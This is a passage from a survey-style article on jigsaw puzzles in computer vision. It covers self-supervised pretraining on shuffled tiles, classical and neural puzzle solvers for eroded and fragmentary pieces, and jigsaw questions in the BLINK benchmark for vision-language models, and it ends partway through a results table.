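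All three changes helped, especially in combination. Going from 100 to 10,000 permutations raised the score by 5 points for ResNet-50 but only 1.9 for AlexNet. ResNet-50's advantage also grew with the number of photographs. Noroozi and Favaro had worked with AlexNet, so their list of 1,000 permutations may have been as long as their network could use.

The score rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of photographs, so adding more brought diminishing returns. The best ResNet-50 trained on puzzles from 1.3 million ImageNet photographs scored 64.5%, and the best one trained on 100 million photographs scored 71.0%, though it also used a longer list. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels scored 88.0%. The kind of photograph also mattered, as 14 million ImageNet photographs, mostly of single objects, did as well on this test as the 100 million, which more often show whole scenes. For recognising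 places, one million of the scene photographs did as well as the 14 million from ImageNet.

When Goyal and colleagues moved from nine tiles to a 4×4 grid with 2,000 permutations, the score fell from 64.1% to 49.8%. They concluded that adding tiles was the wrong way to make the puzzle harder and went back to nine. But the 4×4 grid also had smaller cells, 75 pixels wide instead of 85, which cut the average gap between tiles from 21 pixels to 11. A narrower gap makes seam cues easier to use, so some of the drop may not be due to the number of tiles.

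Goyal and colleagues ran a test that Noroozi and Favaro had not, estimating which way the surfaces in an indoor photograph face, and it gave the most interesting result for spatial reasoning. They froze all but the last stage of each pretrained network and compared pretraining on puzzles with pretraining on labels and on colouring in greyscale photographs, another pretext task.

| ResNet-50 starting weights | Median error | Pixels within 11.25° |
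|---|---|---|
| Random, with the whole network trained | 16.1° | 37.9% |
| ImageNet labels | 17.1° | 36.1% |
| Labels for types of place | 14.2° | 41.8% |
| Colouring, ImageNet photographs | 21.0° | 30.2% |
| Puzzles, ImageNet photographs | 14.5° | 41.2% |
| Puzzles, 100 million photographs | 13.1° | 44.6% |

The rows for ImageNet photographs are the fairest comparison, because the pictures are the same and only the task differs. In those rows, pretraining on puzzles beat pretraining on both labels and colouring, and colouring did worse than starting from random weights. A network that learns where tiles belong therefore seems to pick up something about the geometry of scenes, though it doesn't learn much about what objects are called. Goyal and colleagues conclude that neither puzzles nor colouring teaches high-level meaning effectively.

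### The ranking depends on the network

Researchers usually judged a pretext task by its transfer score with a single network. Kolesnikov, Zhai and Beyer (2019), in *Revisiting Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, compared four tasks on several networks and found that the best task depended on the network. Each score below is the ImageNet accuracy of a simple classifier on frozen features, with every network at the same width. The exemplar task trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of one photograph and different features to other photographs.

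| Network | Rotation | Exemplar | Eight positions | 3×3 puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, version 1 | 43.4% | 46.9% | 50.5% | 45.4% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 47.5% | 45.7% | 46.7% | 41.3% |
| RevNet-50 | 50.4% | 45.6% | 45.0% | 43.7% |
| VGG-19 | 14.6% | 28.3% | 29.4% | 21.1% |

The two versions of ResNet-50 differ only in the order of operations inside each block, and this difference moves rotation from last place to first. VGG-19 is about as good as the others when it trains on labels, but the features it learns from puzzles are about half as accurate as those of either ResNet-50.

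In the table by Kolesnikov and colleagues, the jigsaw puzzle never came first, and the older task with eight positions beat it on every network. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the puzzle because it used only 100 permutations, the fewest that Goyal and colleagues tried. Even so, a better network raised the puzzle's published ImageNet score from 34.7% to 44.6%. Rotation reached 55.4%, and networks trained on labels reached about 75%.

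All the networks solved more than 90% of their puzzles. Among networks of the same design, those with higher puzzle scores tended to have somewhat better features, but this pattern did not hold across designs. Someone without labels would therefore have no reliable way to pick the best network.

The two studies disagree about where in a ResNet the useful features are. Kolesnikov and colleagues found that the features kept improving up to the last layer before the puzzle's answer. Goyal and colleagues found that ImageNet accuracy dropped from 45.7% to 34.2% over the last stage. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Kolesnikov and colleagues put two extra layers between the tile features and the answer, and those layers could do the puzzle-specific work.

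### Predicting the shuffle or ignoring it

A network can identify the permutation only if its features contain information about it. Misra and van der Maaten (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations*, argue that features should instead stay the same when the tiles move, because a shuffled photograph of a cat still shows a cat.

Let v(I) be the features of photograph I, Iᵗ the photograph after shuffle t, and z(t) the shuffle's number on the list. D is the set of photographs, and E averages over shuffles. The two losses, which training makes as small as possible, are then

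puzzle solving: E [ (1/|D|) Σ L(v(Iᵗ), z(t)) ]

pretext-invariant learning: E [ (1/|D|) Σ L(v(I), v(Iᵗ)) ]

The first is small when the features reveal the shuffle. The second is small when they reveal nothing about it. (Misra and van der Maaten write v(I) in the first formula, but a network can only detect a shuffle from the shuffled picture.)

On its own, the second loss has a useless solution, which is to give every photograph the same features. Contrastive learning prevents this by also pushing the features of different photographs apart. With s for the cosine similarity of two sets of features, the training raises

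h = exp(s(I, Iᵗ)/τ) ÷ [exp(s(I, Iᵗ)/τ) + Σ exp(s(Iᵗ, I′)/τ)],

where the sum runs over 32,000 other photographs I′ and τ is 0.07. Recomputing 32,000 sets of features at every step would be far too slow, so the program stores a running average for each photograph. Half of the final loss compares the shuffled tiles with the stored features, and the other half compares the whole photograph with them. Removing the first half leaves contrastive learning without any tiles, which makes a good control.

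| ResNet-50 pretraining | ImageNet | VOC classification | VOC detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving puzzles | 45.7% | 64.5% | 48.9% |
| Contrastive learning, no tiles | 59.0% | 76.6% | 52.3% |
| Contrastive learning with shuffled tiles | 63.6% | 81.1% | 54.0% |
| ImageNet labels | 75.9% | 87.5% | 52.6% |

The new method gained 17.9 points over puzzle solving on ImageNet. Contrastive learning alone accounts for 13.3 of those points, and the tiles account for the other 4.6. Pretrained on one million unsorted photographs, the new method also beat puzzle solving pretrained on 100 million from the same source, scoring 78.8% to 71.0% on VOC classification. These results left little reason to keep scaling up puzzle solving.

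It is less clear that the method works because it ignores the order of the tiles. The main network processes the nine tiles separately, so it never receives a shuffled picture. Only a small final layer combines them in shuffled order. The main network learns to match the nine tiles, taken together, to the whole photograph, which may be useful in itself. However, Misra and van der Maaten report that their method benefits from very large numbers of permutations, up to all 362,880, which supports the original explanation.

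Detection improved by 5 points when the features stopped recording the order of the tiles. This is a little surprising, since the survey *Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2021) notes that detection needs information about where an object is, while classification may benefit from features that ignore it. Detection probably improved because a convolutional network keeps its features in a map laid out like the picture, so a detector can still tell where something is.

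### What took over

From about 2020, contrastive learning and related methods replaced puzzles as the usual way to pretrain a vision network without labels, and masked-image modelling joined them from about 2021. *Bootstrap Your Own Latent* (Grill, Strub and colleagues, 2020) showed that the comparison with other photographs used in contrastive learning was unnecessary. In its method, one network sees an altered copy of a photograph and predicts the features that a second network computes from a different copy. The second network's weights are a slow-moving average of the first one's. Carl Doersch, who had introduced the task with eight positions, was a co-author.

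Masked-image modelling trains a network to fill in the missing parts of a picture. MAE, which was trained this way, did well on Shen and colleagues' puzzle test, which suggests that the method teaches much of what puzzles taught.

### Puzzles as a second loss

Puzzles remained in use as an addition to ordinary training with labels. *Domain Generalization by Solving Jigsaw Puzzles* (Carlucci, D'Innocente and colleagues, 2019) used them to help a network recognise objects in a style of picture it had never seen. The main test covers seven kinds of object in photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The network trains on three of these styles and is tested on the fourth.

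During training the network receives some pictures intact and some cut 3×3 and reassembled in one of 30 orders. It names the object in the intact pictures and the order in all of them, and the total loss is

object loss + α × puzzle loss,

where α sets how much the puzzle counts. Unlike Noroozi and Favaro's network, this one sees the reassembled picture as a whole, so any standard network will do. The tiles touch, which leaves seam cues available.

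| AlexNet, tested on | Labels only | Labels and puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Paintings | 66.7% | 67.6% |
| Cartoons | 69.4% | 71.7% |
| Sketches | 60.0% | 65.2% |
| Photographs | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| Average | 71.5% | 73.4% |

Most of the gain comes from sketches, which have no colour and little texture, so a network has to rely mostly on the arrangement of parts. A ResNet-18 gained 1.5 points on average, again mostly on sketches. The average gains on two other collections were 0.5 and 0.7 points.

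Changing the number of permutations from 5 to 1,000 moved the average by only 1.5 points, though, and nearly every setting beat training on labels alone. A puzzle with five possible answers doesn't require much spatial reasoning, so part of the benefit may come from having a second task that makes it harder for the network to memorise the training pictures.

Puzzles did not work as a replacement for labels here. Carlucci and colleagues started a network of Noroozi and Favaro's design from weights trained on puzzles alone, and it averaged 59.4%. Starting from weights trained on ImageNet labels gave 62.7%, and adding the puzzle loss raised that to 64.9%.

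Other hand-made tasks were used in a similar way. *Towards Efficient and Effective Self-Supervised Learning of Visual Representations* (2022) added rotation prediction to Grill and colleagues' method and to a related one, and both improved.

### Position in vision transformers

A vision transformer already cuts every picture into patches, which makes it well suited to puzzles. It normally adds a position embedding to each patch, a learned list of numbers that marks the patch's place in the grid. These embeddings would reveal the answer, so they are removed to create a puzzle. The network then treats the patches as an unordered set, and no shuffling is needed because a shuffled picture is the same input as the original.

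*Jigsaw-ViT* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2022) adds this puzzle as a second loss when training a network to classify pictures. For the puzzle, the network receives the picture without position embeddings and with half of its 196 patches missing, and has to predict which of the 196 cells each remaining patch came from. Removing patches is meant to stop the network from relying on a few neighbours, but it doesn't rule out seam cues, since a patch away from the border keeps two of its four direct neighbours on average.

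On ImageNet, the puzzle loss raised the accuracy of a transformer with 5 million weights from 72.2% to 74.1%, of one with 22 million from 79.8% to 80.5%, and of one with 86 million from 81.8% to 82.1%. The largest model did not improve on a second, newer ImageNet test set. Chen and colleagues also trained the middle-sized model on three collections with many wrong labels, and they tested keeping the position embeddings in the puzzle part.

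| Training data | No puzzle | Puzzle, embeddings kept | Puzzle, embeddings removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 79.8% | 80.3% | 80.5% |
| Animals, about 8% wrong labels | 87.2% | 87.3% | 88.7% |
| Food, about 20% wrong labels | 84.2% | 84.7% | 86.5% |
| Clothing, about 38% wrong labels | 71.6% | 71.1% | 72.4% |

The puzzle is trivial when the embeddings are kept. On ImageNet, this version still brought 0.5 of the 0.7-point gain, so most of the gain can't come from working out where patches belong. But on the collections with wrong labels, the network gained much only when it had to solve the puzzle. The puzzle may be more useful there because the correct patch positions are known for every picture, even when its label is wrong.

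Chen and colleagues recommend using the puzzle as a second loss rather than first as a pretext task, but their results are mixed. The second loss did better on animals and clothing, while the pretext task did better on food, with 87.3% against 86.7%.

Position embeddings make a transformer more accurate, but they also make its output change more when the patches are shuffled. *Masked Jigsaw Puzzle* (2022) addresses this drawback by shuffling a chosen block of patches and giving them all the same "unknown" embedding. The other patches keep their own embeddings, and an extra loss trains the network to predict their positions. The method improved accuracy on ImageNet, and improved it more on harder versions of the test set. *A Unified Masked Jigsaw Puzzle Framework for Vision and Language Models* (2026) extends the idea beyond vision.

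*Position Prediction as an Effective Pretraining Strategy* (2022) returned to the puzzle as a pretext task. A transformer receives the content of the patches without their positions and predicts where each one belongs. On both images and speech, this pretraining beat strong baselines trained only on labels and came close to the self-supervised methods of the time. It also enabled transformers without position embeddings to outperform transformers that had them. Much of the information in the embeddings must therefore be recoverable from the content of the patches. The result does not show whether the network recovers it by recognising what the patches show or by matching their edges.

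## Programs built to solve puzzles, 1964 to 2026

The networks described so far solved puzzles to learn something else, but an older line of research aims only to put the pieces back in place. Its best programs for square tiles assemble pictures with more than 20,000 pieces without recognising anything in them, so they are good evidence of how far a solver can get with edge matching and search alone.

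### Shape alone

In *Apictorial Jigsaw Puzzles*, Freeman and Garder (1964) described a procedure for solving puzzles whose pieces are all the same grey, so a computer can use only their outlines. They chose the problem to develop techniques for handling arbitrary shapes. Their puzzles had only a few pieces, according to *Solving Convex Partition Visual Jigsaw Puzzles*.

Outlines help more when they are more exact. The convex partition puzzles in the 2025 paper are pictures cut into polygons. A program can solve such a puzzle just by pairing edges of equal length, unless two unrelated edges happen to have the same length, which is very unlikely. But if erosion moves every corner into its piece by up to ε, the length of an edge can change by up to 2ε, and two edges that used to coincide can differ in length by up to 4ε. Every edge within that margin is then a possible match, and the solver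 needs the picture to choose between them.

Demaine and Demaine (2007) proved in *Jigsaw Puzzles, Edge Matching, and Polyomino Packing* that jigsaw puzzles are NP-complete. This means a program can check a finished puzzle quickly, but nobody knows a method that solves every puzzle quickly. Such a method would also lead to quick solutions for many other problems that most experts think are hard.

The theorem concerns the worst case. According to *Solving Jigsaw Puzzles with Linear Programming* (2015), puzzles are hard when many pairs of pieces look equally likely to fit. A wrong pair then goes unnoticed until much later, when the remaining pieces don't fit. Photographs rarely produce such puzzles, because most edges have one clearly best match.

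### Matching two edges

*Benchmarking Content-Based Puzzle Solvers on Corrupted Jigsaw Puzzles* (2025) explains that most classical solvers for square tiles combine a score for how well two edges fit with a strategy for assembling the puzzle from these scores.

The simplest score is the sum of squared differences. Tiles in this literature are usually 28 pixels wide. To test whether tile j belongs to the right of tile i, the program compares the last column of pixels in i with the first column in j:

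D(i, j) = Σ [xᵢ(k, 28, c) − xⱼ(k, 1, c)]²

Here xᵢ(k, m, c) is the value of colour channel c at row k and column m of tile i, and the sum runs over the 28 rows and three channels. A low D means a good fit. Cho and colleagues compared four measures and found this kind the most accurate, according to *DNN-Buddies* (2017).

Squaring has a weakness that shows up even in greyscale tiles with sides only four pixels long. Suppose B belongs to the right of A, and C to the right of D. The edge pixels, from top to bottom, are as follows.

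| Edge | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 | Row 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, right side | 200 | 198 | 90 | 60 |
| D, right side | 185 | 180 | 110 | 85 |
| B, left side | 201 | 199 | 150 | 61 |
| C, left side | 180 | 178 | 110 | 80 |

A and B match almost perfectly except in the third row, where a slanted line in the picture happens to cross the seam. The scores for the four possible pairs are:

| Pair | Sum of squared differences | Sum of absolute differences |
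|---|---|---|
| A and B (correct) | 3,603 | 63 |
| A and C | 1,600 | 80 |
| D and B | 2,793 | 99 |
| D and C (correct) | 54 | 12 |

With squared differences, C looks like the best neighbour for A, because one large mismatch between A and B accounts for 3,600 of their total of 3,603. With absolute differences, B does. In *A Fully Automated Greedy Square Jigsaw Puzzle Solver* (2011), Pomeranz, Shemesh and Ben-Shahar replaced the squares with other exponents because these worked better in practice, and a 2015 solver by Paikin and Tal uses absolute differences.

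Pomeranz and colleagues also introduced a check called best buddies. Two sides are best buddies if each is the other's best match among all the pieces. If fit(i, j, right) is high when j fits well to the right of i, then i and j are best buddies when

fit(i, j, right) ≥ fit(i, k, right) for every tile k, and

fit(j, i, left) ≥ fit(j, p, left) for every tile p.

In the example with squared differences, C is the best match for A, but D is the best match for C. A and C are therefore not best buddies, which gives the program a reason not to join them. D and C are best buddies. Once the program has joined them, B is the only tile left for A, so the misleading score no longer matters.

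Andrew Gallagher's 2012 score is based on how pixel values change near a tile's edge. If the sky in a tile gets lighter by 3 levels per pixel towards the edge, it should keep getting lighter at about the same rate across the seam with a good neighbour.

### From pairs to a picture

Scoring every pair of tiles takes far less computation than trying every arrangement. A puzzle of 10,000 upright tiles has about 200 million possible seams, which a computer can score one by one, whereas the number of arrangements has more than 35,000 digits. But some scores are wrong, so the program must combine them in a way that tolerates errors.

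The solver by Cho and colleagues needed hints, and Pomeranz and colleagues describe two kinds that it could use. One was a few pieces already in their correct places, and the other was a rough, low-resolution version of the picture, which the program estimated from the unordered pieces. The program's ability to make this estimate suggests that the pieces carry some information about layout even before their edges are compared.

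The program by Pomeranz and colleagues needed no hints except the dimensions of the puzzle. Vardi and colleagues describe it as repeating three steps, in which it places pieces one after another according to the fit scores, divides the result into segments that hold together well, and shifts segments to improve the arrangement. The method is greedy, meaning it takes the best-looking option at each point and doesn't explore the alternatives. According to *Pictorial and apictorial polygonal jigsaw puzzles from arbitrary number of crossing cuts* (2020), the method raised the size of solvable puzzles by about a factor of ten, to thousands of pieces.

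Later solvers improved the search. Son and colleagues look for loops, such as four tiles that fit together in a 2×2 block, because a wrong match that looks good at one seam is much less likely to look good at all four. They came close to the highest accuracy possible on the standard test set, which is limited by identical white tiles. Sholomon and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of complete arrangements and repeatedly combines two of them into a new one, preserving groups of pieces that are joined the same way in both. According to the paper on crossing cuts, the current limit is over 20,000 pieces, and earlier genetic solvers had probably already passed what people can manage.

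Unknown orientation enormously increases the number of possible arrangements, but it adds much less work for a program that compares pieces in pairs. Two upright tiles can touch in four ways, or 16 if each may have been turned, so the program has only four times as many seams to score. Gallagher's solver handled such puzzles by joining pieces into a tree, starting from the best matches.

### What erosion takes away

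All these scores assume that the two columns of pixels were next to each other in the original picture. Suppose the sky gets lighter by 3 levels per pixel and erosion has removed 12 pixels between two tiles. The columns at the edges are then 13 pixels apart, so they differ by 39 levels instead of 3. A wrong tile from another part of the sky can easily differ by less.

In *Fix the Match, Not the Solver*, Alali and Ben-Shahar (2026) measured how quickly scores for matching tiles become less accurate as the tiles lose their edges. They cut ImageNet photographs into 7×7 grids of tiles 100 pixels wide, removed up to 6 pixels from every side of each tile, and checked how often each score ranked a tile's true neighbour first in each direction. For the classical scores, this share fell by 40 to 50 percentage points.

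The most common test for puzzles with gaps between the pieces is JPwLEG, short for "Jigsaw Puzzles with Large Eroded Gaps". It consists of 12,000 3×3 puzzles and 12,000 5×5 puzzles made from artworks in the Metropolitan Museum of Art. The gaps are 48 pixels wide in the 3×3 puzzles and 12 pixels wide in the 5×5 puzzles. Each piece is also shifted by up to 7 pixels in a random direction, so lines in neighboring pieces no longer align exactly.

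Classical scores are still somewhat useful across a 48-pixel gap. In the 3×3 puzzles, absolute differences ranked the right neighbour first 42.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight other pieces. Adjoining parts of a painting tend to have similar colours even some distance apart. But these scores were too unreliable to solve most whole puzzles, with the greedy solver getting 11% right and the genetic solver 23%.

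### Predicting the whole arrangement

Many researchers responded by training a network to output the arrangement itself. A network that chooses a cell for each piece separately can put two pieces in the same cell. One remedy is Sinkhorn normalisation, which DeepPermNet used in 2017 and Mena and colleagues used on jigsaws in 2018. The network produces a table of positive scores, with a row for each piece and a column for each cell. The program divides every row by its sum, then every column by its sum, and repeats until every row and column adds up to about 1.

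For example, with two pieces and two cells, piece 1 might score 4 for the first cell and 1 for the second, while piece 2 scores 2 for both. Dividing each row by its sum gives (0.8, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.5). The first column now adds up to 1.3, so the program rescales the columns, then the rows again, and repeats until the table settles at (⅔, ⅓) and (⅓, ⅔). Piece 2 started with equal scores but ends with a higher value for the second cell because piece 1 fits the first one better. Every step is a division, so during training the error in the final table can flow back through all of them to the network's weights. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *GlobalPuzzle* that this lets the network learn visual features and the ordering together.

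Diffusion solvers start with the pieces in random positions and move them into place by removing a little noise at a time. During training, the program adds random noise to the pieces' true positions, and the network learns to undo it using the content of the pieces. DiffAssemble (2024) treats the pieces as nodes in a graph and denoises both positions and rotations. JPDVT, the solver in *Solving Masked Jigsaw Puzzles with Diffusion Vision Transformers* (2024), recovers the position code of each piece and can handle missing pieces. FCViT (2025) instead uses a vision transformer to predict each piece's coordinates directly.

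The table gives the share of puzzles each solver got completely right. The last row is PuzLM (Elkin, Shahar and Ben-Shahar, 2025).

| Solver | ImageNet 3×3 | JPwLEG 3×3 | JPwLEG 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffAssemble | – | 54.2% | 16.4% |
| JPDVT | 68.7% | 71.3% | 0.0% |
| FCViT | 78.9% | 87.9% | 2.5% |
| PuzLM | 87.1% | 84.5% | 32.5% |

(Later papers list JPDVT's 71.3% as the share of correctly placed pieces, but the original paper reports it as the share of whole puzzles.)

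PuzLM is a language model that solves picture puzzles. A program divides each piece into 4×4 patches, compresses each patch, and replaces it with the number of its closest match among 4,096 typical patches. It keeps only the 12 patches along the border, in clockwise order, so each piece becomes a "word" of 12 numbers. A 3×3 puzzle becomes a sequence of 116 symbols, including a separator between neighbouring words. A standard translation model takes this sequence and outputs the cell where each piece belongs.

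The paper's first title was *Seq2Seq Models Reconstruct Visual Jigsaw Puzzles without Seeing Them*. The language model never receives a pixel, but the numbers it does receive encode what the border patches look like. It only has to learn which numbers tend to appear on facing sides, which is a form of seam matching. PuzLM reached its scores with information from the borders alone. Keeping the interior patches as well, which hold most of the content, cut the share of solved JPwLEG 3×3 puzzles from 84.5% to 50.3%. This doesn't prove that content is useless to such a model, because longer sequences are harder to learn from.

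### Better matching or better search

Alali and Ben-Shahar returned to the two-part design and asked which part fails on eroded puzzles. They gave three older solvers a perfect score for every pair of pieces, 1 for true neighbours and 0 for all others. Every solver, including the simplest greedy one, then solved every 5×5 puzzle in JPwLEG. They conclude that the failures come from matching, not search. The solvers' success was nearly guaranteed, though, because the perfect scores already identified which pieces touch and left very little to solve.

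They then built a better score called STITCH, which uses MAE, the network that learned by filling in hidden parts of images, with its weights frozen. MAE turns each piece into 36 sets of numbers, one for each patch. A small trainable network of about 249,000 weights then compares two pieces and returns a similarity between −1 and 1. The program first flips or turns the pieces so that the facing edges are always on the right, which lets one comparison work for all four directions. Training raises the similarity of true neighbours above that of 32 wrong candidates, some from the same picture.

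These are their results on the 5×5 JPwLEG puzzles, with each score plugged into two older solvers. Edge2Vec is a learned score from 2022.

| Score | True neighbour ranked first | Solved by greedy search | Solved by genetic search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared differences | 51.3% | 1% | 16% |
| Absolute differences | 56.3% | 2% | 37% |
| Gallagher's score | 52.6% | 1% | 27% |
| Edge2Vec | 75.0% | 19% | 81% |
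| STITCH | 83.5% | 51% | 95% |

The search method also matters. With Edge2Vec, replacing greedy search with genetic search raises the share of solved puzzles from 19% to 81%, a larger gain than greedy search gets from any change of score in the table. A good search can repair many wrong matches because the position of each piece inside the grid has to be consistent with four neighbours.

The paper's headline result is a gain of 62.9 points over PuzLM, described as the best earlier method, which scored 32.5%. But the same table includes Edge2Vec with a genetic solver from 2013, which reaches 81%, well above every network in the previous table that predicts the whole arrangement. STITCH's gain over that method is 14 points. Absolute differences with genetic search also slightly outperform PuzLM on these puzzles, at 37%.

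STITCH's advantage is clearer when the gaps vary. On the 7×7 photographs its accuracy at finding neighbours dropped by only about 8 points as erosion grew from 0 to 6 pixels per side. At 6 pixels it ranked the true neighbour first 90.0% of the time. Alali and Ben-Shahar also tried repairing the tiles with three image generators and then applying Gallagher's score, and the best reached 66.1%. The generators fill in plausible content that may differ from the original. With 20 of the 49 pieces missing, STITCH still solved 53% of the puzzles, although it had never trained with missing pieces.

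The most informative experiment for spatial reasoning replaced MAE with other frozen networks. Three of the same size and design, trained on labels, on captions, or on matching altered copies of an image, were much worse at finding neighbours, by up to 39.7 points. Alali and Ben-Shahar attribute this to local texture, which MAE's features preserve and the others largely discard. This fits Shen and colleagues' finding that MAE was better at puzzles and worse at naming objects than a network trained to match altered copies. Even when two pieces have clear pictorial content, STITCH gives most weight to the patches along their facing edges, so it still seems to do a kind of seam matching, with features that still work across a gap.

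### Broken fragments

Fragments of real wall paintings don't have straight sides. In *The Missing GAP*, Shahar, Elkin and Ben-Shahar (2026) trained a generative network on the outlines of 958 fragments from Pompeii and used it to cut museum pictures into pieces with irregular, heavily worn edges. The pieces still belong to a regular grid, 3×3 in the GAP-3 dataset and 5×5 in GAP-5. Each dataset has 20,000 puzzles.

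PuzzleFlow resembles a diffusion model, but it works on cells instead of coordinates. During training, each piece sits in its true cell with probability t and in a random cell otherwise, and the network predicts the true cell of every piece. To solve a puzzle, the program starts with a random arrangement and revises it 20 times. It solved 28.5% of the puzzles in GAP-3, compared with 22.6% for a version that predicted all the cells in a single step.

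PuzzleFlow also receives the outline of each piece as an extra image channel. When Shahar and colleagues removed this channel after training, the share of solved puzzles fell to 9.2%, and they concluded that shape is vital. That may be too strong, because a network trained with an input usually does badly without it, and they did not train a version without the channel.

| Solver | GAP-3 solved | GAP-3 pieces | GAP-5 solved | GAP-5 pieces |
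|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search with a classical score | 0.0% | 11.6% | 0.0% | 4.1% |
| PuzLM | 0.0% | 14.8% | 0.0% | 7.8% |
| PuzzleFlow | 28.5% | 62.9% | 0.3% | 29.1% |
| GlobalPuzzle | 68.6% | 81.6% | 19.4% | 48.7% |
| STITCH with genetic search | 81.0% | 89.1% | 47.2% | 66.7% |

The greedy solver scored at chance on both grids, and PuzLM scored barely above chance, even though it had been among the best on square tiles with gaps. STITCH did best after training on GAP pieces, and its only special handling of shape was a black background around each piece.

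GlobalPuzzle tries to judge whole arrangements instead of matching pairs of pieces. One network predicts the quality of a complete arrangement, defined as 0.6 times piece accuracy plus 0.4 times adjacency accuracy, which counts neighbors only if they are in the correct direction. A genetic search then tries to raise the predicted quality, keeping 256 arrangements for 30 generations, and a second network suggests which piece should fill an empty cell. Replacing the quality predictions with random numbers cut the share of solved GAP-3 puzzles from 68.6% to 1.9%. Replacing the suggestions for empty cells with random ones lowered it only to 65.1%, but on GAP-5 it reduced the share of solved puzzles to zero, because the search can no longer find good arrangements by chance among 25! possibilities.

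Wang and colleagues argue that GlobalPuzzle judges arrangements by the meaning of the whole picture. Their experiments don't rule out local cues, since a network that processes the assembled picture can also detect clashes in colour or texture between two pieces. Their comparison also omits STITCH, which appeared a month earlier and did better on both grids by scoring pairs. So far there is no evidence that a solver needs to use the whole picture to do well on these puzzles.

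General-purpose AI agents do much worse. Wang and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Codex with GPT-6 Astra took about ten minutes on average to solve a GAP-3 puzzle and almost never solved one from GAP-5. They treat these attempts as case studies and did not measure a success rate.

### Which way is up

There is one thing that comparing pairs cannot settle. Pahari, Roy and Bhattacharya (2026), in *JIGSYNC*, studied eroded pieces that may each have been turned by a multiple of 90 degrees. Their program, JigSync, estimates for pairs of pieces how far apart they lie and in which direction. It then looks for positions x that agree with these estimates as well as possible. In the simplest case it minimises

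J = Σ |xⱼ − xᵢ − dᵢⱼ|²

where dᵢⱼ is the estimated displacement from piece i to piece j. If every displacement turns by 90 degrees, the best positions turn with them, and each term in the sum keeps its size because a rotation doesn't change lengths. All four orientations of the finished picture therefore get exactly the same J. A program that picks the orientation with the smallest J is really choosing by rounding error.

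JigSync adds a network that judges which way up a piece is from that piece alone. When Pahari and colleagues supplied the true neighbour pairs, the network raised the share of correctly placed pieces in GAP-3 from 16.6% to 36.7%. Without that help, the complete program placed 63.8% of pieces correctly in GAP-3 and 31.8% in GAP-5, slightly more than PuzzleFlow, though it solved slightly fewer whole puzzles.

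How well the network recognises "up" is less certain. It was right for 93.6% of the pieces in GAP-3, but those pieces are all upright, so a network that always answered "upright" would get 100%. In another test, with pieces of a 3×3 puzzle turned by arbitrary angles, a version of the network came within 22.5 degrees of the correct angle 78.4% of the time, compared with 12.5% by chance. But turning an image by such angles blurs it slightly, and Pahari and colleagues acknowledge that they still need to control for this.

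A solver can match every seam correctly and still leave the picture on its side. Turning it upright requires a content cue, such as which end of a tree is the top. Content is much less useful for working out where in the picture a piece belongs. Given only one piece, the network found the right cell 33.9% of the time in GAP-3 and 11.5% in GAP-5, about three times chance in both.

### What a test has to rule out

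Nearly all puzzle tests use upright pieces, so a solver doesn't need the picture's content to work out which way up they go. On clean, upright, square tiles, a program can get close to the best possible score by subtracting columns of pixels to compare edges and searching for the best arrangement. A high score on such a puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a model understands the scene, however many pieces there are. A model that can run code could write this kind of solver itself.

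Solving puzzles with gaps or irregular edges is stronger evidence of spatial reasoning, but only somewhat, because the best solver for them still works on pairs of pieces, using features that favour texture over object identity. Its remaining errors mostly involve dark, nearly uniform pieces and repeated panels of stained glass. Knowing what the picture shows may not help much with these, since Alali and Ben-Shahar suspect that some of the pieces contain nothing that reveals where they belong.

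A low score on clean tiles is easier to interpret, provided the model has read the labels and followed the answer format. A program from 2011 solves such puzzles without recognizing any objects, so a model that can name everything in the photograph but fails the puzzle probably has trouble comparing edges closely or keeping track of the arrangement.

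## 2024 to 2025: puzzle questions put to vision-language models

Until about 2023, researchers who trained networks on puzzles mostly discarded the puzzle solver and kept the features it had learned. They can't do this with a commercial model such as GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images, because outsiders can only send it images and text and read its replies. From 2024, researchers therefore gave finished models puzzles as questions to find out what the models could already do.

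Fu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *BLINK*, argue that earlier benchmarks overestimated how well vision-language models see, because many of the questions can be answered from a rough description of the picture and general knowledge. To check this, they had GPT-4V write a detailed caption for every image, then gave the captions and questions to a text-only version of GPT-4. On MMBench, a popular benchmark, the text-only model scored 5.7 points higher than GPT-4V did with the images, but on BLINK it did no better than guessing.

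BLINK has 3,807 multiple-choice questions based on 14 older vision tasks, including a jigsaw and a test of which of two points is closer to the camera. Fu and colleagues chose tasks that people can mostly solve at a glance but that are hard to put into words.

### One hole and two candidates

For the jigsaw questions, Fu and colleagues cut a photograph into a 3×3 grid and show the model three tiles from the upper left corner, with a hole where the central tile belongs. The model chooses between the central tile and another random tile, so a guess is right half the time. The correct tile continues the picture along its top and left sides, with no gap. Fu and colleagues describe the task as aligning patches by continuity of shape, colour and texture, which nearly defines the seam cue. The hole marks where the tile goes, so the model doesn't have to work out any positions.

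People got 99.0% of the 150 test questions right. GPT-4 Turbo got 66.0%, GPT-4V 62.7% and GPT-4o 58.0%. On a test this short, someone guessing at random would score between 42% and 58% about 95% of the time, so GPT-4o's score is barely distinguishable from guessing.

Some of the lower scores have little to do with how well the models see. Six models scored exactly 54.0%, and a seventh scored exactly 46.0%. Most likely, the six always gave the same letter, which was correct for 81 of the 150 questions, and the seventh always gave the other letter. Qwen-VL-Max got only 5 questions right, far fewer than expected from guessing. Either it identified the tile that fitted and consistently chose the wrong one, or, as seems more likely, the scoring program failed to extract a usable answer from most of its replies.

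Other groups have since run the same task on newer models. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial and open models in April. *Reason Through the Latent! Making Latent Visual Reasoning Necessary* (2026) reported scores in September, and *On the Limits of Scale* (Saxena, Suglia and colleagues, 2026) reported scores in October. Qwen3-VL and Molmo 2 in the table are families of open models, and 4B means four billion weights.

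| Published | Model | BLINK jigsaw |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | People | 99.0% |
| 2024 | GPT-4V | 62.7% |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 58.0% |
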